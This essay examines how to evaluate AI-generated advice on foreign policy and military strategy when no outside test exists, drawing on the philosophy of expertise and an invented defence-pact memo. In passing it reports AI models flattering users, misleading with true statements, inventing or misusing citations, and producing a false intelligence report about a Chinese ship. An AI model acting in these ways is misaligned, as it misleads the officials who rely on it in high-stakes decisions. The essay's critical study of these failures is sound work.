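# Judging AI answers in political science, security studies and military strategy when no outside test exists

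## Why some answers have no outside test

Political science, security studies and military strategy deal with questions such as why wars start, what a rival government intends, and which course of action would best serve a state. People have long taken these questions to professors, intelligence analysts and staff officers, and now also take them to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. These models learn from enormous amounts of text and will write an answer to almost any question. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) report that interest in using them for military and diplomatic analysis is growing well before there is a settled way to evaluate them.

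Someone can check a model's solution to an equation or run a program it has written. Such cases have a ground truth, an independently established right answer to score the output against. Where there is no ground truth, there may still be an external check, meaning a test that does not rely on the judgement of whoever gave the answer, such as an observed outcome, a document or a measurement. But suppose an official asks whether admitting Ukraine to NATO in 2008 would have prevented the Russian invasion of 2022. Informed people disagree, each side has read much of what the other has read, and nobody can name an observation that would settle the question. A field with many questions like that is a contested domain, one where competent people disagree persistently and no accepted test settles the disagreement.

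Philosophers were working on this problem before language models existed, with a human expert in the place where the machine now sits.

### Relying on people who know more

Hardwig (1985) began *Epistemic Dependence* with a list of things he believed without holding any evidence for them: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor, that mass media threaten democracy. He wanted to show that epistemic dependence, which is believing something on another's word when one cannot assess the grounds for it oneself, can be rational. Suppose person A has investigated a claim and holds evidence for it. Person B has no evidence and might not understand A's, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons for believing the claim. Hardwig argued that this is enough to make B's belief rational. Refusing to defer seems worse, since someone who insisted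 on checking everything personally would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs. Experts also depend on one another. One of Hardwig's cases is a physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how a given number in it was obtained.

Hardwig also held that B's reasons are evidence only that A knows the subject, not that p is true. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects that claim but accepts his point about dependence. On either view, B's belief is only as good as A's inquiry.

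Hardwig acknowledges that his argument has limits. He suggests that someone who wants to know how mass media affect voters can go to a political science department and ask who has done the best work and whether it has met serious criticism. That works if the department gives roughly one answer. If the best experts disagree, Hardwig grants that the layperson has no method for choosing between them, and must either suspend belief or settle on one for non-rational reasons. If the layperson cannot find out who the experts are, rational deference becomes impossible. Hardwig adds in a footnote that an expert's view is less likely to be mistaken where sustained inquiry is both necessary for settling the question and effective at settling it. Hardly anyone doubts that particle physics meets this condition, but one might well doubt that the causes of the First World War do, since a century of sustained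 inquiry has not brought historians to agree.

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) takes up the case that Hardwig leaves open, in which a novice faces two experts who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. Most checks that someone can run on an AI answer are versions of these five.

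Many premises in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot judge whether they are true. The novice is also badly placed to judge how strongly they support the conclusion. But the novice can watch two experts debate. If one rebuts every point and the other never does, that is some evidence of who knows more. Goldman puts much less weight on quickness and smoothness, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have those too.

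Agreement is where he is most precise. Let H be the disputed claim and X an expert who believes it. How far X's belief should move the novice depends on a ratio:

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)

If a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice multiplies this by another ratio:

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

When Y is as likely to follow X into an error as into a truth, the second ratio is 1, and Y's agreement adds nothing. Suppose X believes H 80% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false. The first ratio is then 2, and a novice who began at even odds should move to about 67%. A second expert of the same quality who reached the view separately would move the novice to 80%. A hundred disciples of X, who would agree with X either way, would leave the novice at 67%. Experts' agreement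 is therefore useful to other people only if the experts might have caught each other's mistakes. This is one reason to think Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, is right that thinking for oneself is still a good ideal for experts, even if Hardwig has shown that it is a poor one for everyone else.

Goldman points out that credentials and ratings are an indirect form of agreement, since the people who award them check that a candidate shares the field's methods and basic beliefs. An expert's interests are easier for an outsider to see. He cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A bias shared by a whole discipline is much harder to spot, and it also undermines agreement within the discipline as evidence.

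That leaves track record, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best source. He argues that novices can assess it even in a field whose answers they cannot judge at first, because they may be able to check some of those answers later. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Once outsiders have verified a few experts in this way, they also have some reason to trust the people whom those experts train and vouch for. Much of this trust therefore depends on outsiders being able, at some point, to see who was right.

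### Domains where only experts can recognise experts

Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a domain a cognitive island if only experts can recognise other experts in it. This requires that outsiders have no test for expertise in the domain, and that the domain has no link to another where they do have one.

The second condition matters because outsiders who cannot judge a field directly can sometimes judge it through its link to another field. Few people can assess particle physics, but laypeople can see that nuclear reactors run. Because nuclear engineers depend on particle physics, working reactors give laypeople some reason to trust the physicists. Nguyen takes this idea, "indirect calibration", from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. Nguyen's likeliest candidates for islands are morality and aesthetics, which have nothing like the reactor for outsiders to check.

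Michael Cholbi argued that expert moral advice is useless because only experts can identify an expert, and they don't need the advice. Nguyen replies that expertise comes in degrees. Most people who want advice already know something and can build on it. They may notice that a colleague reaches the same conclusions faster. If an adviser keeps producing arguments that, on reflection, are better than their own, they have a reason to rate the adviser above themselves. A friend whose judgement holds up wherever they can assess it is probably also worth hearing on matters they can't assess themselves. I find it hard to see how anyone could work in a foreign ministry without relying on colleagues in all these ways.

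All of these methods rely on the judge's own ability, so they can reinforce the judge's mistakes. Someone who badly misunderstands a subject will tend to find advisers perceptive when they share the misunderstanding. Those advisers will state the mistaken view more clearly than the person could, and the person will become more confident in it and judge the next adviser by the same faulty standard. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can happen without laziness or malice. Listening to everyone indiscriminately is not an obvious way out. In computer models by Bert Baumgaertner, which Nguyen discusses, that policy helped only on the assumption that confident people tend to be correct. Rival camps also cannot settle their quarrel by turning to experts, because each camp ranks the experts by its own standards. Nguyen's example is libertarians and progressives choosing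 among economists, and hawks and doves choosing among strategists would presumably do the same.

Political science and strategy meet the two conditions only in part, and how far they do depends on the question. A satellite image can confirm a claim that tanks have gathered near a border. Votes test an election forecast. Trade statistics help show whether sanctions cut a country's oil exports, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the sanctions changed its leader's mind. Strategy also involves many facts that can be checked, such as how much ammunition an army holds and how much weight a bridge will bear.

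These links justify less trust in a theory than they seem to, because the testable facts don't depend on the theory. Working reactors are evidence for particle physics because their design depends on the physics being right. A theory of deterrence may draw on facts about missile ranges, but the missiles would fly just as far if the theory were wrong. An adviser can therefore get every range and tonnage right and still give little reason to trust their judgment on whether a threat will deter. Nguyen uses the term "cognitive swamp" for near-islands, where tests and links exist but are obscure or hard to use. His example is high-end finance before the mortgage crash, and much of strategy looks similar.

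### What takes the test away

Pozniak and Sania group the obstacles under three headings. The headings are useful, though they come from a workshop paper, and this part of it is based on older work in international relations rather than new experiments.

The first reason is representation: the situation is hard to write down in a form one could score. The rules of the board game *Diplomacy* fix what players can do, but real diplomats can invent new moves and negotiate away the institutions that enforce the rules. As a result, cases are few and unlike one another. A doctor sees hundreds of patients with the same complaint, while crises between nuclear-armed states are rare, and each has its own leaders, weapons and history. Someone who wants to know whether a policy "usually works" must first decide which past cases count as similar, and that decision is itself disputed.

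In a 2009 article, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set two conditions for trusting expert intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the expert must have had long practice with feedback good enough to learn them. Experienced firefighters and nurses can meet both conditions. Long-term political forecasting, in their view, fails the first, and they warned that an expert's own confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. They were writing about human intuition, but the conditions seem to apply to language models too. A model may have processed far more writing about July 1914 than any historian could read, but this gives it more commentary on the same case rather than more cases to learn from.

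Inference, the second heading, means working out the true state of affairs from poor information. Some of what an analyst needs is unobservable in principle. Nobody can rerun 2008 with a different NATO decision, so any claim about what a policy achieved relies on a comparison with events that never happened. Other facts are known to someone but hidden from the analyst, because governments conceal their preferences, bluff about their resolve and plant false signals. Pozniak and Sania note that states also have reasons to hide which AI systems they use and how they evaluate them, and that vendors have commercial reasons to say little about failures. They acknowledge that governments may hold better tests in classified form, but these don't help outsiders.

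The third heading, specification, covers what would count as success. A government may want security, legitimacy, economic advantage and its own survival in office all at once, with no fixed weighting among them. Two analysts can agree on every consequence of a ceasefire and still disagree about whether it was good, because one counts the lives saved this year and the other counts the territory permanently lost. Data alone cannot decide what to count, because that decision is partly political, as Pozniak and Sania say.

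The effects of a diplomatic decision can also take years to appear, and by then so much else has happened that nobody can trace them to a single choice. The official who took the advice may have retired, and the developer may have replaced the model that gave it. Political forecasts, unlike forecasts of eclipses, can also change the events they predict. Suppose a model warns that a neighbour will attack in the spring, the government mobilises, and no attack comes. The warning may have been wrong, or the mobilisation may have deterred the attack, and the quiet spring is consistent with both. If a government instead arms because a model predicts hostility, the neighbour may arm in reply and make the forecast look correct.

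Victory or defeat in war is weak evidence of whether a plan was good. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a commentary on military AI from the US Army War College, explains that a failed plan may still have been the best one available, and that a successful plan may have rested on spurious correlations. Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle has a right answer, and more data and computing power can often bring us closer to it. A mystery has no objectively correct solution, so we have to judge responses to it in some other way. Pfaff treats identifying an enemy vehicle as a puzzle and predicting what the enemy intends as a mystery.

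That second classification seems too quick, because questions that lack a test today differ in their prospects of getting one. If a general has already signed the order to attack, there is a fact about his intention, and a defector or an archive may one day reveal it. This is a puzzle, and as with Goldman's point about eclipses, an outsider may later be able to check the answer. If the general has not made up his mind, there is no fixed intention to discover yet. Whether his opponent ought to strike first depends on how one weighs the risks, which no archive will reveal.

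Pfaff proposes judging the whole team of people and machines by how well it revises its understanding of events over repeated rounds of decisions. This standard is reasonable for a long campaign, but much less useful to a government deciding whether to go to war, because the government may make that decision only once.

### When the adviser is a machine

Everything so far would hold for a human adviser. A language model makes several of Goldman's five sources weaker.

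When a human expert answers every objection promptly and in order, that is at least a sign of preparation, because preparing takes effort and most people cannot fake it for long. A language model can produce an orderly reply to nearly any objection within seconds, and will usually do the same for the opposite side on request, so its fluency is very weak evidence that it is right about the subject. Goldman thought that having the last word in an exchange was a fair if inconclusive sign in a human expert, but it is much weaker evidence when one party never runs out of replies.

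When an AI model answers in place of a human analyst, the interests that could bias the answer are the developer's rather than the analyst's. A human analyst who is badly wrong in public may lose standing or a job, which gives outsiders some reason to think the analyst has taken care. A model has no career to lose. Its developer has reputation and revenue at stake, but these may depend far more on how customers like the product overall than on whether its answer about a particular border dispute was sound. Someone checking for bias has to examine the developer's incentives and choices, which are harder to see than the sponsor of a drug trial.

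One model can also advise thousands of people in rival ministries and allied capitals, far more than the few officials a professor advises. Pozniak and Sania warn that shared vendors and model families can create correlated failures across governments. By Goldman's second ratio, if five analysts reach the same conclusion after consulting the same model, and would have followed it just as readily had it been wrong, their agreement counts as only one opinion. An outsider who does not know that they all used the same model will mistake it for five independent opinions.

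The least visible change is in training. Developers commonly refine a model by having people compare answers and then adjusting the model towards the answers they prefer. When a mathematics problem has a known solution, the developer can reward correctness directly. A question about Iranian intentions has no answer key, so training rewards what a rater, or another model standing in for a rater, found convincing. On a cognitive island, this builds Nguyen's trap into the adviser, because people who may be unable to recognise good strategic judgement are selecting for what looks like it to them. The problem can continue in use, because models also show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the opinion the user has shown. A person with a poor grasp of a subject used to have to find a like-minded expert, but a sycophantic model may become one during a conversation. None of this proves that a given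 answer is wrong, and how badly such training distorts strategic advice is an empirical question. But an answer's persuasiveness is weak evidence in its favour, because training selects for something close to persuasiveness.

Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing an AI answer is, which affects whether it should be trusted. Most accounts of testimony require a speaker who intends to communicate something. In the master's thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) presumes that current AI systems have no such intentions, but notes that some philosophers are more willing to attribute intentions to them. If the systems have none, their output is not testimony in the ordinary sense. Some writers respond by changing the concepts. According to Bell, Ori Freiman coined "AI-testimony" for such outputs, and Rico Hauswald revised the notion of an epistemic authority so that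 an AI system can count as one. Bell doubts that new definitions do much to settle when reliance is justified. He proposes keeping the old concepts and treating the system as if it were a human testifier, as scientists use a model of something they cannot study directly, while keeping track of where the likeness fails.

Another option is to treat the output as an instrument reading. People rely on a barometer because someone has compared its readings with known pressures, not because they trust it as they would a friend. This approach suits a model that classifies vehicles, since engineers can compare its labels with real vehicles, but there are no known values for the merits of a strategy. Accuracy in identifying tanks does not show that a model can judge alliances.

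The testimony view gives little support for trusting AI answers in these fields, even though some philosophers hold that a hearer may accept what a speaker says unless there is reason not to. Goldman gives the example of a man who sits in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. He may believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. A model asked about a foreign leader's private intentions is often in the speaker's position, because it can draw only on what other people have written. The permission to believe a speaker also lapses when another speaker disagrees, which nearly always happens in a contested field.

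So the two views lead to much the same practical conclusion. Neither supports trusting the adviser on everything it says, and Hardwig's formula still applies: the user needs good reasons to think that there are good reasons behind the particular claim. A model may state in one sentence, and in the same tone, where a division was last Tuesday and what its commander will do next. A reader could be justified in relying on the first claim while having no grounds for relying on the second.

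## Splitting an answer into claims that can and cannot be checked

The memo below is invented, and so are its countries and figures. B is an island state, and its larger neighbour, A, has been threatening it. An official in B asks an AI model whether to sign a defence pact with a distant power. The model replies:

1. A has commissioned 14 landing ships since 2020.
2. In a dataset of past cases, fewer attacks followed where a threatened state had signed a defence pact.
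3. The chance that A blockades B within the next 12 months is 15%.
4. A pact would halve that chance.
5. A's leaders find the status quo tolerable.
6. B should sign.

All six sentences sound equally confident, but they need different checks. The number of landing ships is a fact that can be checked in documents. The finding about past pacts comes from a data analysis, so it depends on how someone chose and coded the cases. The 15% is a forecast with a set date. The claim that a pact would halve the risk is a counterfactual, because it compares two futures and B will live through only one. Claim 5 is an interpretation of intent. Claim 6 is a recommendation, which weighs B's safety against whatever B gives up for the pact.

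Intelligence analysts have sorted statements like this for decades. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent describes an officer briefing from aerial photographs. The officer first reports a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which the camera recorded. He then says it is almost certainly a military airfield. That can be known, but he has inferred it from the parked aircraft and the buildings. Finally, he says the owners will probably extend the airfield one day. Perhaps nobody can know that, since the owners may not have decided. Kent, who headed the board responsible for US national intelligence estimates, thought the most important passages of intelligence writing contain far more estimates than facts, because governments guard most closely what their rivals most want to know.

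Splitting can go too far. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) sensibly requires that the extracted claims follow from the original text and together capture everything in it that someone could verify. But it also points out that splitting has no natural stopping point. "California and New York banned plastic bags" contains a claim about each state, and also the claim that California exists. It seems enough, for a memo like this one, to stop when the pieces no longer need different checks. For example, the type, number and date of the ships can stay in one claim because one look at a naval register covers all three.

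Vague wording causes more trouble. In 1951 Kent's board called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ran from about 20% to 80%. The memo's 15% is clearer, but "blockade" still needs a definition. If A's coastguard starts inspecting every third cargo ship, readers will disagree about whether the blockade has begun.

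| Claim | What would count against it | How soon | Cost | Who could look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 14 new landing ships (documentary fact) | Naval registers or shipyard images showing another number | Days | Low | Anyone with public records or commercial images |
| 2. Fewer attacks after pacts (data analysis) | A rerun that fails, or a result that vanishes when the coding changes | Days to weeks | Moderate | A trained analyst with the dataset |
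| 3. 15% chance of blockade (dated forecast) | A poor record over many such forecasts; one outcome shows little | 12 months for this one | Low, apart from the wait | Anyone, once "blockade" has a definition |
| 4. A pact halves the chance (counterfactual) | Only indirect evidence, such as similar cases | Never directly | High | Specialists, who will probably disagree |
| 5. A's leaders tolerate the status quo (reading of intent) | Orders, intercepted messages, a defector, an archive | Days or decades | High | Intelligence services now, historians later |
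| 6. B should sign (recommendation) | Errors in the other claims, or weights that B does not share | No date | Political argument | B's government and public |

It is also impossible to test both the forecast and the counterfactual. The 15% presumably describes a year without a pact, which nobody will see if B signs next month. If B refuses, that year will provide a weak test of the forecast, but nobody will see what a pact would have done.

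Evidence can refute a reading of intent more easily than it can confirm one. In September 1962 a US intelligence estimate judged it unlikely that the Soviet Union would deploy offensive missiles to Cuba, and soon afterwards the United States found them there. CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* counts the estimate among the intelligence community's greatest blunders. Had the search found nothing, the estimate's account of Soviet thinking could still have been wrong, since Moscow might have wanted to send missiles but held back for some other reason. Likewise, a blockade would be evidence against claim 5, but a year of peace would do much less to confirm it.

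### Which claims carry the recommendation

One way to find out is to change each claim in turn and see whether the advice survives. Let L be the harm that a blockade would do to B, and C the full cost of the pact on the same scale, including lost trade with A and the danger of being drawn into the distant power's wars. On the memo's figures, a pact lowers the chance of a blockade from 15% to 7.5%. Signing is then worthwhile if

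0.075 × L > C

So signing is justified only if a blockade would be more than about 13 times as bad as the pact's drawbacks. The memo gives neither L nor C. If the chance of a blockade without a pact is 10% rather than 15%, the required ratio rises to 20. If the pact provokes A and raises the chance, no ratio justifies signing on these grounds. Whether A has 12 or 14 new landing ships matters to the formula only if it leads someone to revise the 15%. The formula is crude because it ignores everything after the first year and treats national autonomy as a quantity. Even so, it shows that the advice depends mainly on what a pact would do and how B ranks its losses, which are the parts B is least able to test.

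It is harder to tell how the memo's reading of intent bears on its advice. An official who favours signing may take "A's leaders find the status quo tolerable" to mean that A will tolerate a pact. A colleague may reply that a pact would end the status quo. Both can accept the claim and draw opposite conclusions, because the memo never states the premise that would connect the claim to the advice.

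Automated fact-checkers tend to discard these claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) instructs a model to keep events, quantities and attributed statements, and to drop normative opinions, unattributed speculation and suggestions. This rule would keep the claims about the ships and the dataset, drop the advice to sign, and probably drop the claims about the pact's effect and A's leaders. That is reasonable for fact-checking, but a memo could then earn a perfect score based only on the two claims that matter least. The rule would also treat "Analysts say that A's leaders find the status quo tolerable" as verifiable, because a checker can confirm that analysts said it, although B would learn little about A's leaders from that.

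*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) sorts the memo's claims almost backwards. It treats speculation about the future as unverifiable unless the sentence contains a condition, because a checker can then assess whether the sentence is logical and plausible. "If B signs, the chance will halve" therefore counts as verifiable, while the plain 15% forecast does not. But later events will provide at least some evidence about the 15% forecast, and they can never show both of the futures that the conditional compares. Anyone who receives an accuracy score for a memo should therefore ask which claims were left out and what counted as checking the rest.

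### Task cards

Pozniak and Sania propose that evaluators write a task card for each job they want a model to do, instead of asking whether it is good at foreign policy. The card defines a bounded task, the human's role in it and what would count as success. It also separates what evaluators can score directly, what experts must judge, and what evaluators should treat as unresolvable.

A card for the sample memo would list the ship count and the rerun of the data analysis as directly scored, and add the blockade forecast once the year is over. Experts would judge the effect of a pact and the intentions of A's leaders, though agreement among experts has its own problems. The weighing of safety against autonomy would stay unresolved. An official could use the card without any formal evaluation, since it records in advance which parts of the answer no check will settle.

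Pozniak and Sania sort the tasks into five stages of foreign-policy work. In research, a model maps the actors, their interests and their constraints, and evaluators look for missing actors, untraceable sources and unmarked uncertainty. In analysis, the model looks for signs of escalation, and evaluators check its probabilities, its false alarms and whether its caveats remain in the final text. In strategy, it drafts options, which evaluators score for trade-offs, legal feasibility, less escalatory alternatives and the objections a critic would raise. In execution, it reviews draft language and flags ambiguous clauses and obligations. In monitoring, it tracks whether the parties comply with an agreement, and evaluators check that it stays consistent over time and passes doubtful cases to a person.

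The sample memo would do badly in the strategy stage, which calls for several options, because it offers only one. It doesn't mention that B could also buy coastal missiles, stockpile fuel or negotiate with A. An evaluator can mark the memo down for this without knowing whether B should sign. If B signs, evaluators can check the execution and monitoring stages against the treaty text, which makes those stages easier to test than the decision to sign. Pozniak and Sania present the stages as an illustration and report no trial of them in a ministry.

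They also want evaluators to compare people working alone, the model working alone, and people working with the model. This comparison matters for the memo too, because officials have always given ministers advice that mixes ship counts with guesses about intent. An AI memo that does the same may still improve on what the ministry had before.

Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 research records, dated from 2018 to 22 April 2026, to show how little testing of this kind exists. They matched titles and abstracts against lists of terms, then had a language model judge the likely candidates and a sample of 500 rejected records, 1,370 in total. The model accepted 413 as broadly relevant, most of them on cyber and information operations. A manual check reduced these to 12 papers. Seven use games, mostly the board game *Diplomacy*, as a stand-in for statecraft. The other five deal with battlefield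 decision aids, wargames, escalation, territorial disputes and ethics in international events.

Twelve papers is about 0.015% of the total, but that percentage means little because much of the collection comes from general machine-learning venues, where nobody would expect to find foreign policy. The count itself is more informative, though the screen covered only public work, did not include full texts, and missed or excluded some relevant papers. *WARBENCH* (March 2026), which tests nine models on military decisions, is not among the 12. Neither is the 2025 Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark, which Pozniak and Sania themselves cite. None of the 500 rejected records checked was a direct miss. Even if that sample was random, the result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 0.6%, or some 450 papers among the more than 75,000 rejected records, though the real number is probably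 far smaller. The literature does look thin, but 12 is not a reliable estimate of its size.

### True claims that mislead

An answer can mislead even when every claim in it holds up, which is easy to miss when splitting it into claims encourages readers to judge it by how many do. Suppose the distant power abandoned its last two small allies, and the model found this but left it out. Every sentence in the memo could pass its check, and B's official would still get a false impression. *RCMN* (2026), a study of public discourse, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, whether or not its individual statements are true. It counts omission and unsupported inference among the causes of this gap.

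Even the order of true statements can mislead. If the memo described A's new ships and then B's talks with the distant power, readers would take the talks as a response to the ships, although A might have ordered the ships because of the talks. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested whether automated checkers can detect this kind of misleading order. They broke 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events and had a model retell the events in a misleading order. They then scored how well checkers told the honest summaries from the rearranged ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. FactScore, which verifies statements one at a time, scored 50.5. The best checker, a small model that read each text as a whole, scored 64. Newer models may well do better when they read the whole text, but a checker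 that looks at each statement separately cannot detect the order.

Training on human feedback may make the problem worse. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares models before and after this training and measures, among other things, paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. Paltering rose by only 4.1% on political questions, the relevant test here, compared with 57.8% in a test about selling products.

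Readers are poor at noticing what is missing. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, gave 1,261 Americans an article about whether a school that was losing its water supply should merge with another. Some read three arguments for merging and three against, while others read only one side. Those who read one side felt just as well informed as those who read both, and were more confident in their recommendations. Of those who read both sides, 55% recommended the merger. That share was 33 percentage points higher among people who read only the arguments for merging, and 32 points lower among people who read only the arguments against.

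B's official can remedy this by asking another writer, who has not seen the first memo, to make the best case against signing, and then comparing the two memos. If the second contains an important, checkable fact that the first lacks, such as the abandoned allies, the official has probably found an omission. Gehlbach and colleagues tried something similar by giving the missing arguments to half of the readers who had seen only one side. Overall, these readers then recommended the merger about as often as people who had read everything from the start. But about two-thirds of them kept their first recommendation, and groups that start on opposite sides can average out to the middle without many people changing their minds. The school was also fictitious, so no reader began with a settled view, whereas officials usually have one on a question like B's. So it seems wise to read both memos before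 forming an opinion.

A counter-memo cannot reveal what both writers missed, and two models trained on much the same text may have the same gaps. Its existence also proves little, because someone can write a competent case against almost any policy. The official still has to decide whether an omission matters. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), which tests for misleading omissions in news previews, avoids this problem by treating the full story as the authoritative account. The official has no such account of B's next ten years.

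The official can also score the memo for coverage, using as a checklist the eight types of omission that *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) found in news. These include missing background, comparisons, consequences and viewpoints. The paper found that real news simplified complex issues more often than false news did, so an omission alone is not a sign of deceit. The official can also check whether the memo states its own limits, which AI systems often fail to do. In *DEER* (2025), a test of AI research reports, the systems scored particularly low on stating what they had covered, what they had left out and what they had assumed.

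To compute a coverage score, someone has to list what belongs in the answer. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) generated such lists from Wikipedia for 144 research tasks and hid them from the AI agents being tested. The best agent covered 57% of the listed items. When a different model rebuilt ten of the tasks and their lists, the same agent's score fell from 57% to 40%. The questions changed too, so the lists may not explain the whole drop, but the score depends on who sets the test. For the question about B's pact, a hawk would list the harm from looking weak and a dove would list the risk of provoking A, so each would find gaps in a memo that the other called complete.

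People can agree fairly well on whether an answer is one-sided. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, had two experts apply a common standard of neutrality to AI answers about the news, and measured their agreement at 0.72, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They acknowledge that experts can agree and still be wrong, and that another panel might have set a different standard. A memo can also present both sides fairly and still be wrong about the pact's effect.

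### Judging a strategy as a whole

Some critics would object that splitting an answer into separate claims hides how the parts of a plan affect one another, which a strategist has to judge. For example, B's new ally may take two years to build a base, and A may decide to act before it is finished. That danger comes from the pact and A's fleet together, so checking either alone would not reveal it. Pozniak and Sania anticipate a related complaint, that benchmarks oversimplify contested political judgement. They agree that ranking models on diplomacy as a whole would be useless, but reply that their cards cover only bounded tasks and that a person then combines the pieces.

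This addresses the complaint about league tables but leaves the difficult part to the person. Scoring stated trade-offs helps a little. An evaluator can require the memo to say what B would give up, how A might respond while the base is being built, and which finding would reverse the advice. These answers give the official more to challenge but no way to weigh them, and the task card has no score for that weighing.

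## Checking the facts, sources and data under an answer

The easiest claim to check in the memo on B's defence pact is that A has commissioned 14 landing ships since 2020. Suppose the model cites a newspaper article, a think-tank brief and a piece in a shipping magazine for it. Three sources look like good support, so a busy official might well move on to the forecast.

### From citation to origin

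The official should first open all three documents, because language models sometimes invent references with plausible authors and titles. In this case all three exist.

The next step is to find the relevant passage in each document and compare it with the claim. The newspaper reports 14 landing ships. The brief refers to 14 "amphibious vessels", which might include smaller craft. The magazine article is about ships that A has launched, and a navy may launch a hull a year or more before it commissions the finished ship. The memo uses the word "commissioned", which none of the three documents supports.

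Then the official looks for the original source. The brief cites the newspaper, the newspaper credits the magazine, and the magazine's writer took the number from a press release by A's navy. The press release is 18 months old, and its total includes two ships that had not yet entered service. So A had commissioned 12 ships at that point, if its navy was telling the truth, and may have commissioned more since.

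The last step is to count independent origins rather than citations. Here, all three documents repeat one press release from a party to the dispute, and that party may have reasons to exaggerate its strength. The documents add nothing to the press release, just as an expert's disciples add nothing to the expert's view in Goldman's argument.

A second origin would be a count of the ships made without the press release, such as an analyst's count from satellite images of A's shipyards. A naval register might also work, but its editors may have copied the press release too, so it is worth asking them where they got their figure.

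Copying is often harder to see than in this example. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media* estimates how often one news outlet uses a quotation because another has used it. Of the cases in which other Russian outlets used a quotation after state-controlled media had, the study estimates that about 24%, on average, happened because state media had used it. The figure was similar for Radio Echo Moscow, which the study treats as independent of the state. Most of the overlap therefore had some other cause, such as a speech that everyone covered, but a story in an independently owned outlet does not necessarily have an independent origin.

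The memo's claim about past pacts needs the same kind of check, but of a dataset instead of a document. The official, or more likely an analyst, should confirm that the dataset exists, read how its compilers defined "threatened" and "attack", and see which year it ends in. Then the analyst should rerun the comparison. A second dataset with the same result is weaker support than it looks if its compilers started from the first one's list of wars. These checks will not reveal whether someone analysed sound data in a biased way.

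### The Chinese ship

A recent case shows what can happen when nobody checks the facts under an AI answer in time. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, describes an alarming intelligence report that circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

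Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells CNN's account of the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked at the intelligence more closely and found the mistake.

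CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. The account comes from unnamed sources, four of whom described the preparations for boarding.

The many outlets that carried the story were retelling CNN's, and some details changed. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* and Ynetnews report that the chatbot combined the open and secret material, while The Indian Express reports that the analyst gave it the mixture. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because a tool that finds its own material can go wrong in ways that a tool working from supplied documents cannot. The outlets also disagree about whether one source or two called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

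Three US senators later asked for inspectors general to investigate. Their letter, as quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, refers to "a public report" of the incident, and Gulf News notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened. The letter is therefore not a second source, even though it comes from people with access to secrets, but an investigation might provide one.

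If CNN's account is right, the analyst could have checked the claim about the cargo. The analyst had information from the manifest and could have asked a specialist what the listed material was and what people use it for. Working out its use may have needed some judgement, since many industrial goods have both civilian and military uses, but it was much easier than guessing a government's intentions. Officials eventually found the error, before anyone boarded the ship.

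The standard report format probably made a check seem unnecessary. Commanders are used to trusting intelligence reports in this format, which is reasonable as long as an analyst has to spend time examining the evidence to produce one. AI can now produce the format without that examination, so anyone who receives such a report has to ask what someone did to establish the claim.

### How often citations fail

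An invented citation is fairly easy to catch because the document cannot be found. It takes longer to catch a citation to a real document that does not support the claim. Even professional firms miss invented citations. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for an Australian government report on the welfare system after an academic found that it cited works that did not exist. Deloitte had prepared the report partly with AI.

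*DeepTRACE* (2025), by Venkit, Laban and colleagues, is the measurement closest to the memo's case. They put 303 questions to AI search tools and to "deep research" systems, which search the web at length and write a report with references. Some questions required expertise, and others concerned contested public issues. They split each answer into statements and checked whether the cited sources supported them. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems. Answers on the contested issues were often one-sided, even from the deep research systems. A language model did much of the scoring, so the figures include some of its errors.

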